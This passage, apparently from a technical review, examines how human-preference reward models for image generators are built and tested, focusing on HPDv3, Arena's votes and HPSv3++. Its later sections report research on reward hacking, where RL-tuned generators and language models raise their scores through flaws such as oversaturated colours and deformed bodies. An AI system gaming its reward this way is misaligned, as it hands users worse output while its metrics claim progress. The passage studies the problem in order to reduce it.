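*Linear-DPO* (2026) describes a way to tune generators directly on preference pairs. It uses only the 210,008 HPDv3 pairs (18% of the dataset) made up of photographs and images from FLUX.1-dev, Kolors, Stable Diffusion 3 and HunyuanDiT. The paper argues that HPDv3's older images may hold back stronger generators.

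None of these experiments isolates the effect of newer images on a reward model. Arena's votes span 14 months, so researchers could test this by training one model on votes from spring 2025 and another on the same number from spring 2026, then comparing both on the most recent generators.

### Many single votes or fewer agreed labels

HPDv3 and Arena's dataset took a similar amount of human effort. At least nine people judged each of the 652,000 newly annotated pairs in HPSv3's training mix, for a total of at least 5.9 million judgements. Arena collected slightly fewer votes, but they covered about eight times as many pairs.

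Single votes are noisy, but Bradley-Terry training doesn't need every label to match the majority. Suppose 60% of people prefer image A to image B. Over many similar pairs, single votes favour images like A 60% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41. A majority vote of nine people picks A 73% of the time, which raises the gap to 1.0. If developers also keep only the pairs on which at least eight of the nine agree, A wins 95% of the remaining cases and the gap rises to 2.9. The images stay in the same order, but the reward model learns to treat a mild preference as nearly certain.

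Repeated judgements still help identify careless annotators, whose mistakes may not cancel out. An annotator who always picks the brighter picture, for example, adds a bias that more votes of the same kind would reinforce.

Agreement between annotators also depends on which images they compare, so a developer could raise it by pairing good images with bad ones, without more careful annotation. The choice of images may explain part of the gap between the average agreement that Ma and colleagues report for HPDv2 (59.9%) and HPDv3 (76.5%). In Wu and colleagues' data, annotators agreed 78.1% of the time overall, but 88.2% of the time when they compared photographs with images from VQGAN+CLIP, an early generator.

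### What close pairs can teach

People's choices tend to be closer when both images are good, and an agreement filter removes these close pairs. Suppose a million judgements are spread over 111,000 pairs, nine per pair, and that half of the pairs split people 60 to 40 and half 90 to 10. If the filter requires at least eight of the nine votes to agree, about 47,000 pairs remain, and only 4,100 of them are close. With one vote per pair, the same million judgements would cover 500,000 close pairs. If better generators raise the share of close pairs to three quarters, the filter leaves only 28,000 pairs in total.

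Some pairs with close votes are worth removing from the preference data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style theory of deep learning, notes that labels can become noisy and expensive when the two options are too similar. But a vote can be close either because the images are nearly identical or because each is better in a different way.

A simplified reward model shows the difference. Suppose it adds up features of an image, such as lighting and the drawing of hands, and has to learn a weight for each. The amount that one vote reveals about a weight is proportional to

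p(1 − p)x²

where x is the difference between the images in that feature and p is the chance that people prefer the first image. For near-identical images x is close to 0, so the vote reveals almost nothing.

Suppose both weights are 1, and one image leads by 2 in lighting but trails by 1.6 in hands. The total gap is then 0.4, so p is 60% and the formula gives 0.96 for lighting. If the images differed only in lighting, by the same 2 points, p would be 88% and the result would be 0.42. The close pair is more than twice as informative because people's choices on it show how they trade lighting against hands, though other pairs are needed to help separate the two weights. An agreement filter would usually discard the close pair along with the near-identical ones.

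Letting people declare a tie can help tell the two kinds apart. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared 400 pairs of images from differently trained versions of a generator. When two annotators both chose a winner, they chose the same one 83.8% of the time. With ties included as a third answer, agreement was only 0.49 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement of 83.8% between two options would give a kappa of up to 0.68, so the annotators probably often disagreed about whether the images differed enough to choose a winner.

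### Two generators or one

When the two images in each pair come from different generators, a reward model can learn mostly to recognise the better generator. Suppose one generator's images score 2 points higher on average, and the gap in any given pair is randomly half a point larger or smaller. Guessing gives an average training loss of 0.69. Recognising the generators reduces it to 0.385, and judging the individual images as well reduces it only to 0.372. Recognising the generators therefore achieves about 96% of the possible improvement, so training puts little pressure on the model to learn to judge individual images.

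RL fine-tuning compares images from one generator, so it needs a reward model that can judge between them. *HPSv3++* gives this as a reason for building HPDv3++ entirely from same-generator pairs, and adds that pairs with large differences in generator strength may encourage reward hacking. Training on about 190,000 of these same-generator pairs raised accuracy on Qwen-Image test pairs from 67.2% to 74.7% for aesthetics and from 67.4% to 79.8% for text-following. Accuracy on the HPDv3 test, where most pairs compare different generators, fell from 77.6% to 76.5%.

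The shortcut helps less when two generators are evenly matched. If voters prefer one of them only 57% of the time, recognising it reduces the penalty from 0.69 to 0.68, and the model has to judge the images themselves to do better. Arena has more than 100 generators, so it can provide many such pairs. This may be why its votes were useful for fine-tuning FLUX.2-dev even though they always compare different generators. But the two generators in a pair still differ in style, so the model may learn which style voters like instead of which sample is better.

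Same-generator pairs have the opposite problem, as two samples for one prompt can look almost the same. Generating more samples and pairing the best with the worst widens the gap. If quality follows a bell curve, two random samples differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, while the best and worst differ by 2.5 among six samples and 3.5 among sixteen. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of image inpainting (filling in missing parts of a picture), built pairs for training generators this way, using existing reward models to pick the best and worst samples. It found that pairs chosen by HPSv2 led to reward hacking. People could label such pairs instead, but if a reward model selects the candidates, the differences people see still depend on what the model fails to detect.

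## Can one reward model be trained to cover both weak and strong generators?

In its developers' tests, HPSv3++ (June 2026) judges images from Qwen-Image better than HPSv3 does, and it is almost as accurate as HPSv3 on two tests with images from much weaker early generators. The gains on Qwen-Image are large, but their cause is unclear, and Qwen-Image is the strongest generator known to be in those tests. HPSv3++ is trained in two stages. The first adds preference pairs from Qwen-Image while trying to preserve what the model learned from HPDv3. The second makes the score depend on how capable the generator seems and how far its RL fine-tuning has progressed.

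One way to cover new generators is to keep collecting human choices on their images, as Arena's developers did for the reward model in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, but this takes millions of votes. The HPSv3++ team labelled images from only one new generator and used unlabelled images to try to cover the rest.

### The best and worst of six

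The new dataset, HPDv3++, starts from 185,401 prompts, 69% of them in English and nearly all the rest in Chinese. The team added many prompts about sports, other activities and written text. Qwen-Image then generated six images for each prompt, more than 1.1 million in all.

According to the paper's appendix, annotators picked the best and worst of all six images, once for aesthetics and once for text-following. The main text describes comparisons of two images sampled from the six, but the appendix seems to give the fuller account. If the images were indistinguishable on one criterion, the team discarded the group for that criterion. For text-following, annotators checked details such as the number of objects, their positions, people's actions and the lettering. For aesthetics, they had to give structural errors priority, so an image with a badly deformed body could not be the best, however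 good its lighting.

After cleaning, about 117,000 aesthetic pairs and 95,000 text-following pairs remained. The team had removed duplicates, noisy prompts, and pairs on which both HPSv3 and Qwen3-VL-32B disagreed with the annotators.

Choosing the best and worst of six produces clearer pairs than choosing two images at random, but it also makes the test easier than the job a reward model has in RL fine-tuning, where the middle images of a group count too. A simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose quality within a group follows a bell curve, annotators always find the true best and worst, and the model's score is the quality plus a random error. The model's accuracy on random pairs is then

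P = 1 − arccos(ρ) / π

where ρ is the correlation between its scores and the true quality. A model that is right on 88% of the best-worst pairs has a correlation of about 0.58, which gives 70% on random pairs. One that is right on 79% of the best-worst pairs would manage about 64%. Those two percentages are roughly what HPSv3++ achieves on text-following and aesthetics, so its accuracy within an RL group is probably a good deal lower than its test results.

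### Adding new pairs without losing the old ones

Training a network on new data can erase what it learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Stage 1 uses orthogonal gradient projection, which is meant to prevent this. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the network. Together they give the direction in which the training penalty rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way.

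At every step, the program calculates one gradient from a batch of HPDv3++ pairs (g_new) and another from a batch of HPDv3 pairs (g_ref). It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives g_new · g_ref. A positive sum means that an update for the new pairs also helps with the old ones, and the program applies g_new unchanged. If the sum is zero or negative, it uses this instead:

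g_proj = g_new − (g_new · g_ref / |g_ref|²) g_ref

In a network with just two weights, the new gradient might be (2, −1) and the reference gradient (1, 3). Their dot product is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 3 = −1. Because this is negative, the gradients conflict, and an ordinary update would make the model slightly worse on the old pairs. The squared length of the reference gradient is 1 + 9 = 10, so the formula adds a tenth of (1, 3) to (2, −1), which gives (2.1, −0.7). This is at right angles to the reference gradient, because 2.1 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = 0, so a small step along it leaves the penalty on the old pairs about the same. The step still gives 98% of the improvement on the new pairs (4.9 instead of 5 for the same step size).

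The more strongly the two sets of pairs conflict, the less the network learns from the new pairs. If the new gradient were (−1, −3), the exact opposite of the reference gradient, the projection would be zero and the network would learn nothing from that batch.

The protection is approximate and holds only for small steps and for the old pairs in the current batch, a tiny sample of the 285,000 reference pairs. The optimizer, AdamW, also rescales the update for each weight separately and carries over momentum from earlier steps, so the final update is no longer exactly at right angles to the reference gradient.

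Stage 1 preserved most of the old accuracy, losing only 1.1 percentage points on HPDv3. But the team didn't report a version trained on the same pairs without the projection. Stage 1 made only one pass through the data, about 3,000 updates, at a very low learning rate, so it might have caused little forgetting even without the projection. Mixing old and new pairs in each batch, another simple remedy, would also have been a useful comparison.

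Annotators judged aesthetics and text-following separately, but Stage 1 trains a single score on both sets of labels. If one image of a pair is more attractive and the other follows the prompt more closely, the two labels rank the pair in opposite orders, and a single score cannot match both. *DyCoRM* (2026) describes a reward model that avoids this conflict by taking the judging criterion as an input. HPSv3++ instead takes information about the generator as an input.

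### A score that depends on the generator

After Stage 1, the model still scores every image by the same rule. The HPSv3++ team argues that one fixed rule can't suit generators of very different quality. In pictures from a weak generator, a missing leg may decide which image people prefer, while in pictures from a strong one the choice may depend on skin texture. Stage 2 therefore changes the score to

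r = f(E(x, y), c, t)

Here x is the prompt, y is the image, E is the vision-language model and f is the scoring head. The value c is the generator's capability, and t is the progress of its RL fine-tuning, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. A small added network, the Capability Encoder, estimates c from the image's features, but the user has to supply t.

Both values act through a method called FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation), which adjusts each internal feature h of the scoring head:

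h′ = γ(c, t) × h + β(c, t)

The network learns how the multiplier γ and the added amount β depend on c and t. Suppose image A has 3 points for anatomy and 1 for texture, while image B has 2 and 2.5. With equal weights, B leads by 4.5 to 4. If the multiplier doubles the weight of anatomy, A leads by 7 to 6.5. In this example, the added amount could change the order only if it differed between the two images.

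During training, each group contains images from a single generator, and they all share one capability value. It is less clear what happens in ordinary use. According to the HPSv3++ model card, the model infers capability from the image, and users don't enter it. Users should set t to 0 when ranking images and raise it steadily from 0.3 to 1.0 during RL fine-tuning. According to the documentation for an unofficial compressed version, the composition of a batch can affect the conditioning. The same image may therefore get a different score when it is processed with different images, so anyone comparing scores from separate runs should check for this.

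### Training on images without labels

In Stage 2, the team froze the image encoder and the language model and trained only the scoring head, the Capability Encoder and the layer that connects the two frozen models. The labelled data consisted of 111,650 aesthetic pairs from HPDv3++ and included no text-following labels.

The unlabelled images come in groups, each made for one prompt by one version of a generator. Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Qwen-Image each produced one group for each of 11,914 prompts. Another 3,000 prompts were split evenly between SDXL and FLUX.1-dev, which produced one group per prompt at each of six points during RL fine-tuning, bringing the total to 53,742 groups. The set has limited coverage of strong generators, since Qwen-Image is the only one newer than 2024 and none of its images come from RL fine-tuning.

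Seven terms make up the training penalty. The weights show how much each one counts before differences in their typical size.

| Term | Weight | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled preferences | 5 | A higher score for the image that annotators found more attractive |
| Cross-generator ranking | 2 | A particular order between images from different generators |
| Score spread | 1 | Larger differences between the scores within a group |
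| Adaptive spread | 2 | A larger relative increase in spread for stronger generators and later RL steps |
| Spread limits | 3 | A spread within a fixed range around that of the Stage 1 model |
| Capability prediction | 1.5 | A capability estimate close to a target value |
| Score size | 0.03 | Scores that don't become extreme |

The ranking term applies the Bradley-Terry rule to images from two generators. No person compared these images, so the term presumably treats the image from the generator assumed to be stronger as the winner, with Qwen-Image ranked above SDXL and SDXL above Stable Diffusion 1.5. These labels will usually be right, but they will be wrong whenever the weaker generator made the better image.

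The spread term is −log(1 + s), where s is the standard deviation of the scores in the group. Raising s from 1 to 2 reduces the penalty by 0.41, while raising s from 5 to 6 reduces it by only 0.15, so the incentive to spread the scores out weakens as s grows.

For each of two groups of images, the adaptive term divides the current spread by the spread that the Stage 1 model gave to the same images. The group from the stronger generator or the later RL step should have the higher ratio by a set margin, and the penalty grows with any shortfall.

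The limits keep that ratio close to a target of 1 + 0.4t, where t is 0 before RL fine-tuning and 1 at the end. The ratio should stay between 0.85 and 1.15 when t is 0, and between 1.10 and 1.60 when t is 1. Training therefore keeps the spread of the model's scores at each step near a value the team chose in advance.

### Does a wider spread mean better judgement?

The design depends on a reward model spreading its scores widely when it can tell images apart. This is a reasonable expectation because Bradley-Terry training heavily penalizes a large score gap in the wrong direction. When a model can't predict which image people will prefer, giving both similar scores minimizes its expected loss.

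The team found some support for the idea by measuring the average spread over 500 groups from each of two generators. On Qwen-Image pictures, which were new to the original HPSv3, the spread rose from 2.79 before Stage 1 to 5.63 after it. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures, which the team counts as already familiar, it rose only from 3.53 to 3.65, so Stage 1 did not simply stretch all scores.

But better judgement may not be the only reason for the larger spread. The Stage 1 labels compare the best image of six with the worst, after a filter had removed many disputed cases. A model trained on such labels learns to give Qwen-Image pictures widely separated scores, even if its ability to rank them stays the same.

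The spread of a reward model's scores is a poor measure of how well it distinguishes better images from worse ones, because multiplying the scores by a positive constant changes the spread but not the ranking. Suppose three images have scores of 2, 2.5 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.41. Multiplied by four, the scores are 8, 10 and 12, and the standard deviation is 1.63. Pairwise accuracy stays the same, and so do the group-relative advantages, because their formula divides by the standard deviation. The predicted probabilities do change. The gap between neighboring scores grows from 0.5 to 2, which raises the predicted chance that people prefer the better-scored image from 62% to 88%.

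Random errors also widen the spread of a reward model's scores. If a perfect model's scores gained random errors with the same spread, the overall spread would grow by 41%, but accuracy on random pairs would fall from 100% to 75%.

The team's own experiment suggests the same. When the team trained the Stage 1 model to maximize the spread of scores on unlabelled images, accuracy on HPDv3 stayed at about 77.5% for 3,000 steps. When it trained the model to minimize the spread, accuracy fell from 77.3% to 75.5%. The experiment shows that narrowing the spread does harm, but widening it brought no improvement. The team nevertheless takes the result as support for its approach.

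A narrow spread of scores can be correct, because a good reward model should give similar scores to images of similar quality. A generator's images for one prompt often become more alike during RL fine-tuning. In the team's example, the spread of HPSv3's scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82 during fine-tuning, while the spread of HPSv3++'s scores rose from 1.23 to 2.67. The team regards HPSv3's narrower spread as a loss of the ability to distinguish quality, but the images may have differed less in quality. Human judgements of those images would be needed to determine which model was right.

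Another test kept the images fixed and changed only the value of t from 0 to 1. The average score spread rose from 0.99 to 1.21 on Qwen-Image groups, from 1.24 to 1.60 on SDXL groups and from 0.72 to 1.05 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 groups. The spread increased at every step in 98.3% of groups. This confirms that the model responds to t as intended, but the model was explicitly penalized in training for not doing so. To help in RL fine-tuning, t has to change the relative positions of the scores, not just stretch them, and the team reports only its effect on spread, not on accuracy.

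These spread figures are also hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. At t = 0, the final model's spread is supposed to be close to the Stage 1 model's, so the Stage 1 spread would be about 1 for Qwen-Image, but the other analysis gives 5.63. Different test images could explain part of this more than fivefold difference, but probably not all of it.

### What the accuracy tests show

The table compares HPSv3 and HPSv3++ on human preference pairs. MJ-Bench is a benchmark for models that judge images.

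| Test pairs | HPSv3 | HPSv3++ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv3 | 76.9% | 86.7% | +9.8 points |
| GenAI-Bench | 70.8% | 76.3% | +5.5 |
| MJ-Bench, match with the prompt | 69.0% | 69.8% | +0.8 |
| MJ-Bench, quality | 97.6% | 98.7% | +1.1 |
| ImageReward | 66.8% | 66.0% | −0.8 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 72.2% | 70.5% | −1.7 |
| HPDv3++, aesthetics | 74.5% | 79.1% | +4.6 |
| HPDv3++, text-following | 73.3% | 88.1% | +14.8 |

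The small losses on ImageReward and Pick-a-Pic suggest that HPSv3++ judges older generators nearly as well as HPSv3 does. The Pick-a-Pic comparison is uncertain, though. Ma and colleagues reported 72.8% for HPSv3, slightly more than the 72.2% shown here, while Yang and colleagues got only 65.1% using the official procedure. If the HPSv3++ team tested their own model with the official procedure but copied the HPSv3 figure, the apparent loss may be a gain.

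The results on HPDv3++ need a correction in the other direction, because the filter makes HPSv3++'s 88.1% higher than it would be on unfiltered pairs. The filter removed the pairs on which both HPSv3 and Qwen3-VL-32B disagreed with the annotators. HPSv3++ builds on HPSv3's training and on Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller, close relative of Qwen3-VL-32B, so those pairs would probably have been hard for it too. The filter doesn't guarantee a high score, since HPSv3 with the Qwen3-VL backbone reached only about 67% on both criteria before Stage 1.

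The filter also limits how much the new labels can correct HPSv3. Pairs on which people disagree with HPSv3 are the most useful for correcting it, but the dataset keeps them only if Qwen3-VL-32B's choice matched the human one. Mistakes that both models share can therefore remain after training.

### Where the extra ten points come from

The team tested the model after Stage 1, then tried three versions of Stage 2 that differ only in how they treat the Capability Encoder.

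| Version | HPDv3 | HPDv3++, aesthetics | HPDv3++, text-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 with the Qwen3-VL backbone | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After Stage 1 | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| Stage 2, encoder pretrained and frozen | 77.8% | 75.1% | 80.9% |
| Stage 2, encoder pretrained and trainable | 81.8% | 77.1% | 85.3% |
| Stage 2, encoder trained from random weights | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

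After Stage 1 alone, accuracy on HPDv3 is slightly below HPSv3's 76.9%, so the whole gain on that test comes from Stage 2. This is surprising because Stage 2 froze most of the network and, according to the text and the appendix, used no labels from HPDv3. One figure caption names HPDv3 rather than HPDv3++ as the source of the labelled pairs. That is probably a mistake, but if the caption were right, the model would have trained on more pairs like those in the test, and the gain would be much easier to explain.

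A wider spread can't explain why the order of the scores changed, because users set t to 0 for ranking, and at that setting the limits keep the spread close to its Stage 1 level.

Ma and colleagues built the HPDv3 pairs by comparing images from different generators, or generated images with photographers' work. Stage 2 trains the model to rank one generator's images above another's, and the Capability Encoder learns to estimate how strong each generator is. A model that recognises strong generators and raises the scores of their images would do well on HPDv3 without judging individual pictures any better.

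A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the stronger generator made the preferred image in 85% of test pairs. A reward model that is right on 82% of these pairs and 48% of the others has an overall accuracy of 77%. If it learns to favour the stronger generator, its accuracy might rise to 95% on pairs where that generator made the preferred image and fall to 40% on the others. Its overall accuracy would rise to 87%, even though it had become worse at recognising when the weaker generator made the better image.

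Researchers could use existing data to check whether HPSv3++ improves on HPSv3 partly by recognising generators. Ma and colleagues list the generator of each image in their test file, so it would be easy to measure how accurately a program could predict preferences from generator names alone. HPSv3++'s accuracy on pairs in which the weaker generator won would be even more informative. If it is lower than HPSv3's on the same pairs, the gain comes at least partly from recognising generators.

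The results on Qwen-Image pairs suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Both images in each pair come from the same generator, so recognising the generator doesn't help the reward model choose between them. Yet Stage 2 raised accuracy on text-following from 79.8% to 88.1% without any text-following labels. With 4,465 test pairs, this gain is far too large to be chance. The three versions of Stage 2 also rank in the same order on all three tests, which suggests that much of the gain on HPDv3 and on the Qwen-Image pairs has a common cause.

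The ranking term may itself have taught the reward model to judge how well an image follows its prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.5 often leaves out objects or generates the wrong number of them, while Qwen-Image follows prompts far better. A reward model trained to rank Qwen-Image's pictures first can learn to detect missing objects rather than the generator's style, and can then use that ability to compare two Qwen-Image pictures. The aesthetic labels could also have helped if the images annotators found most attractive were often the ones that best followed the prompt.

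However, the version with the frozen encoder is a problem for this account. The team says the three versions differ only in the encoder, so this one had the same ranking pairs and aesthetic labels, and its encoder had already learned to identify which generator made an image. Yet it gained only 1.1 points on text-following and 1.3 on HPDv3. Neither the extra training nor a ready-made estimate of the generator was enough by itself. Most of the improvement appeared only when the encoder could learn during Stage 2.

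A trainable encoder may give the model a new route from the image to the score that bypasses the frozen layers. The capability value could then carry information about the quality of the picture, not just the capability of the generator. That would fit the finding that an encoder trained from random weights did better than one first trained to identify generators, though each version seems to have been trained only once. Researchers could test this by holding the capability value fixed while scoring the test pairs. If accuracy on Qwen-Image pairs fell sharply, the encoder would be acting as a second measure of image quality.

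Overlap between training and test images could also inflate the text-following result. HPDv3++ has 212,000 pairs but only about 185,000 prompts. If each prompt supplies at most one pair per criterion, at least 27,000 prompts must appear in both the aesthetic and the text-following data. Unless the team put all the images for a prompt on the same side of the split, some text-following test images were also aesthetic training images. Stage 2 went through the aesthetic pairs twice, at 20 times the main learning rate of Stage 1, which gave the model more opportunity to memorize them. The gain was small with the encoder frozen, so overlap is unlikely to be the main cause unless the memorization happened in the encoder.

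Removing one loss term at a time would help narrow down these possibilities. Without the ranking term, for example, the model would not be trained directly to rank one generator above another. If its accuracy on HPDv3 stayed near 86.7%, there would be little reason to worry that it relies on recognising generators.

### Above the level of Qwen-Image

HPSv3++ describes Qwen-Image as a frontier generator, but by 2026 newer systems were far better. The top of the reward model's capability scale is therefore well below the generators that developers now want to judge. The Capability Encoder learned this scale from Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image. When it processes a picture from GPT Image 2.5, it may treat the picture like one from Qwen-Image, or it may produce a value unlike any the scoring head received in training.

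Even among generators as strong as Qwen-Image, the labels cover only Qwen-Image's outputs. Another equally strong generator might make different mistakes or have a different style, and a reward model trained to compare Qwen-Image samples might miss them. The team acknowledges this limitation and adds that the dataset leaves out specialised fields such as medicine and scientific illustration. It also notes that people's preferences depend on cultural context and faithfulness to a style, which the two criteria don't cover directly.

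The team also acknowledges limits to the conditioning. The unlabelled images cover a small part of the possible combinations of generator and RL step, and may not represent unseen generators or much longer fine-tuning. The team calls the method a step towards broader calibration, not a complete solution, and says that generators can still exploit the reward model's blind spots, for instance with subtle structural errors or repetitive patterns. A user study with fine-tuned versions of Qwen-Image favoured HPSv3++ over HPSv3, but that again concerns the generator whose images were labelled.

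No one seems to have independently replicated the accuracy results. The unofficial compressed version makes HPSv3++ easier to run, needing about 9 gigabytes of graphics memory, but its documentation includes no accuracy test. MMRB2 would be a good first test, since HPSv3's accuracy on its image-generation pairs was only about 60% and neither HPSv3 nor HPSv3++ was used to select those pairs. A clear improvement there would be much stronger evidence that the new training carries over to generators outside the model's training data.

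## What happens when a generator is trained to raise its score?

RL fine-tuning usually raises a generator's preference score, but the images often improve for a while and then get worse. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Arena's researchers fine-tuned FLUX.2-dev on a preference score alone. The score kept rising, while image quality soon levelled off and then fell. This is called reward hacking, and it can happen even with a reward model that ranks generators well.

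### Why training is harder on a reward model than ranking

In a ranking test, the reward model has no influence on the images. Suppose it wrongly gives 3 extra points to one image in a thousand because of an odd texture. The generator's average score rises by only 0.003, and its rank almost certainly stays the same. But RL fine-tuning makes high-scoring images more common. Arena's training program scores 1,152 images before each update, so about one would have the texture, and the update would make the texture slightly more likely. Over many updates, it can spread to most of the output.

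The usual penalty for moving away from the original generator is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the new generator's output differs from the old one's. With this penalty, the ideal end point of training follows a simple formula:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

Here β is the weight of the penalty. If β is 1 and the images are otherwise equally good, 3 extra points multiply an image's odds by 20, and the share of images with the odd texture rises from 0.1% to 2%. If β is 0.3, the odds grow 22,000-fold and the share reaches 96%. Training rarely reaches this end point, but it moves the generator toward it. A larger β would limit both the texture and real improvements.

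Random scoring errors alone would not make the images worse. Suppose scores and true quality both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.6. The highest-scoring of 16 images is then about 1.8 standard deviations above average in score and 1.1 in quality, so quality still improves, but by less than the score. Quality would fall only if there were another problem, such as errors that grow as fine-tuning makes the images less like those the reward model was trained on.

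*Rethinking Prompt Design for Inference-time Scaling in Text-to-Visual Generation* (2025) describes a method that searches for high-scoring images during generation. The search often produced crude results, with the text of the prompt printed on the image. Search alone was enough to find this flaw, since the generator's weights had not changed.

How training scales the scores also matters, because dividing by each group's standard deviation magnifies tiny gaps. According to *CANDOR* (2026), the code for Flow-GRPO partly avoids this by dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation. If the batch's standard deviation is 1, scores of 8.9, 9.0 and 9.1 give advantages of −0.1, 0 and +0.1 instead of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Pref-GRPO instead replaces the scores with the results of comparing images in pairs. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*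 (2026) lists it among several recent attempts to reduce reward hacking.

### Measured curves, first for language models

The best-known measurements of this effect come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then used these to select a language model's answers or to train the language model. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

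For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants for a given reward model (this β is unrelated to the penalty weight). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and is back to its starting value when d is 5. For RL, the logarithm of d replaces the d inside the brackets. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the researchers could predict the gold score for other sizes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) summarises the practical result: larger reward models and more training data can reduce the problem, but it persists.

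Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the smaller model's score at a given distance from the original language model but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. In their experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping the training early.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of preference data to the formula. The gold model had 70 billion weights, and the reward models trained for the study had 0.6 to 4 billion. The new formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. In both studies, though, the gold model is a neural network, so the curves do not show when people would start to notice a decline.

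Studies of diffusion models have found similar effects but no equally general formula. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) examines the problem in Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tuned with PickScore, HPSv2 or an aesthetic score. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) plots text match and image diversity against the score during training, so methods can be compared at the same score. Its method kept more of both than the alternatives, including most of those with a KL penalty.

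In *Carve3D* (2023), which fine-tunes a generator to make consistent views of a 3D object, the KL divergence grew during training and correlated with overoptimisation, so it may be a useful warning sign. For diffusion models, developers can't calculate the divergence between finished images directly, so they add up the differences at each denoising step to get an upper bound. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that finding a good weight for the KL penalty takes a lot of computation and that the penalty still gives a poor balance between reward and diversity.

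### A score trained on five million votes, used alone

Arena's researchers fine-tuned two strong generators using either their own reward model or PickScore. As in their experiment on the number of votes, Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the best of five saved versions with the original generator, and GPT-5.4 then judged the same version.

| Generator | Reward | Win rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
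|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | Arena's reward model | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| FLUX.2-dev | PickScore | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Ideogram 4 | Arena's reward model | 26.6% | 28.5% |
| Ideogram 4 | PickScore | 33.4% | 40.3% |

None of the runs clearly improved on the original generator, and both Ideogram runs made it much worse, even though they included an extra reward for correctly written text. The true results are probably slightly worse than the Gemini figures, because the researchers used the test prompts to pick the best version from each run. The judges were AI models rather than people, and their scores for FLUX.2-dev trained with Arena's reward model differ by 9 points.

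The decline was clearest in text-following. With both rewards, FLUX.2-dev's win rate on this criterion was below 50% and kept falling during training. With Arena's reward model, however, its win rate on general visual quality stayed at 50% or higher. The fine-tuned generator added generic decoration and left out things the prompt asked for. The researchers attribute this to the use of a single score. If richer lighting adds 2 points and leaving out a requested object subtracts 1, a picture with both changes scores 1 point higher, and training reinforces them.

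### What the flaws look like

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared four rewards by fine-tuning Janus-Pro, an autoregressive generator, for about 3,000 steps with each. The rewards were HPSv2, an object detector, a vision-language model trained to judge how well an image follows its prompt, and a combination of HPSv2 and the detector. They tracked eight automatic measures during training.

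Each reward mainly improved the measures most like itself. Training on HPSv2 raised the preference and aesthetic scores but lowered the measures of objects and meaning, and the measures collapsed soon after 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or the text-following model raised the measures of objects and meaning but lowered the preference and aesthetic scores. PickScore, which none of the runs used as a reward, didn't improve steadily in any of them. Combining HPSv2 with the detector gave more even results but didn't remove the problem.

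The pictures show these biases too. Training with HPSv2 produced glaring, oversaturated colours and striking backgrounds, while the other two rewards produced plain scenes with the requested object in the centre. All the runs produced deformed shapes, including bent tennis rackets, people with extra limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To test whether reward models penalise such flaws, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one visibly flawed image for the same prompt. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, or 53%, which is no better than guessing. The figure was 42% for a general aesthetic score and 68% for ImageReward, with ties counted as half for ImageReward, so preference models differ in how well they detect broken shapes. The researchers did not train a generator with ImageReward or test HPSv3.

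They then built ArtifactReward, which scores an image by the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no" when asked whether the image contains unrealistic flaws. A program repeatedly rewrote the question to improve the answers on about 200 labelled images. ArtifactReward was right on 80% of the pairs, but this figure is too high if those pairs include images used to improve the question.

The next table shows how adding ArtifactReward to HPSv2 changed the results. GPT-4o rated the images on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge. Higher ratings are better.

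| Training reward | Realism, 1B generator | Aesthetics, 1B generator | Realism, 7B generator | Aesthetics, 7B generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Training with HPSv2 raised the 1B generator's realism by 0.10 but lowered the 7B generator's by 0.07, and slightly reduced how well the 7B generator's images matched their prompts. The larger generator had fewer obvious faults for HPSv2 to help correct, so more of its increase in score may have come from effects such as stronger colours. This fits the concern that an older reward model may be less useful for stronger generators. However, two sizes of one generator are too few to establish a rule, and the grades come from another AI model.

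### HPSv3 and HPSv3++ as training rewards

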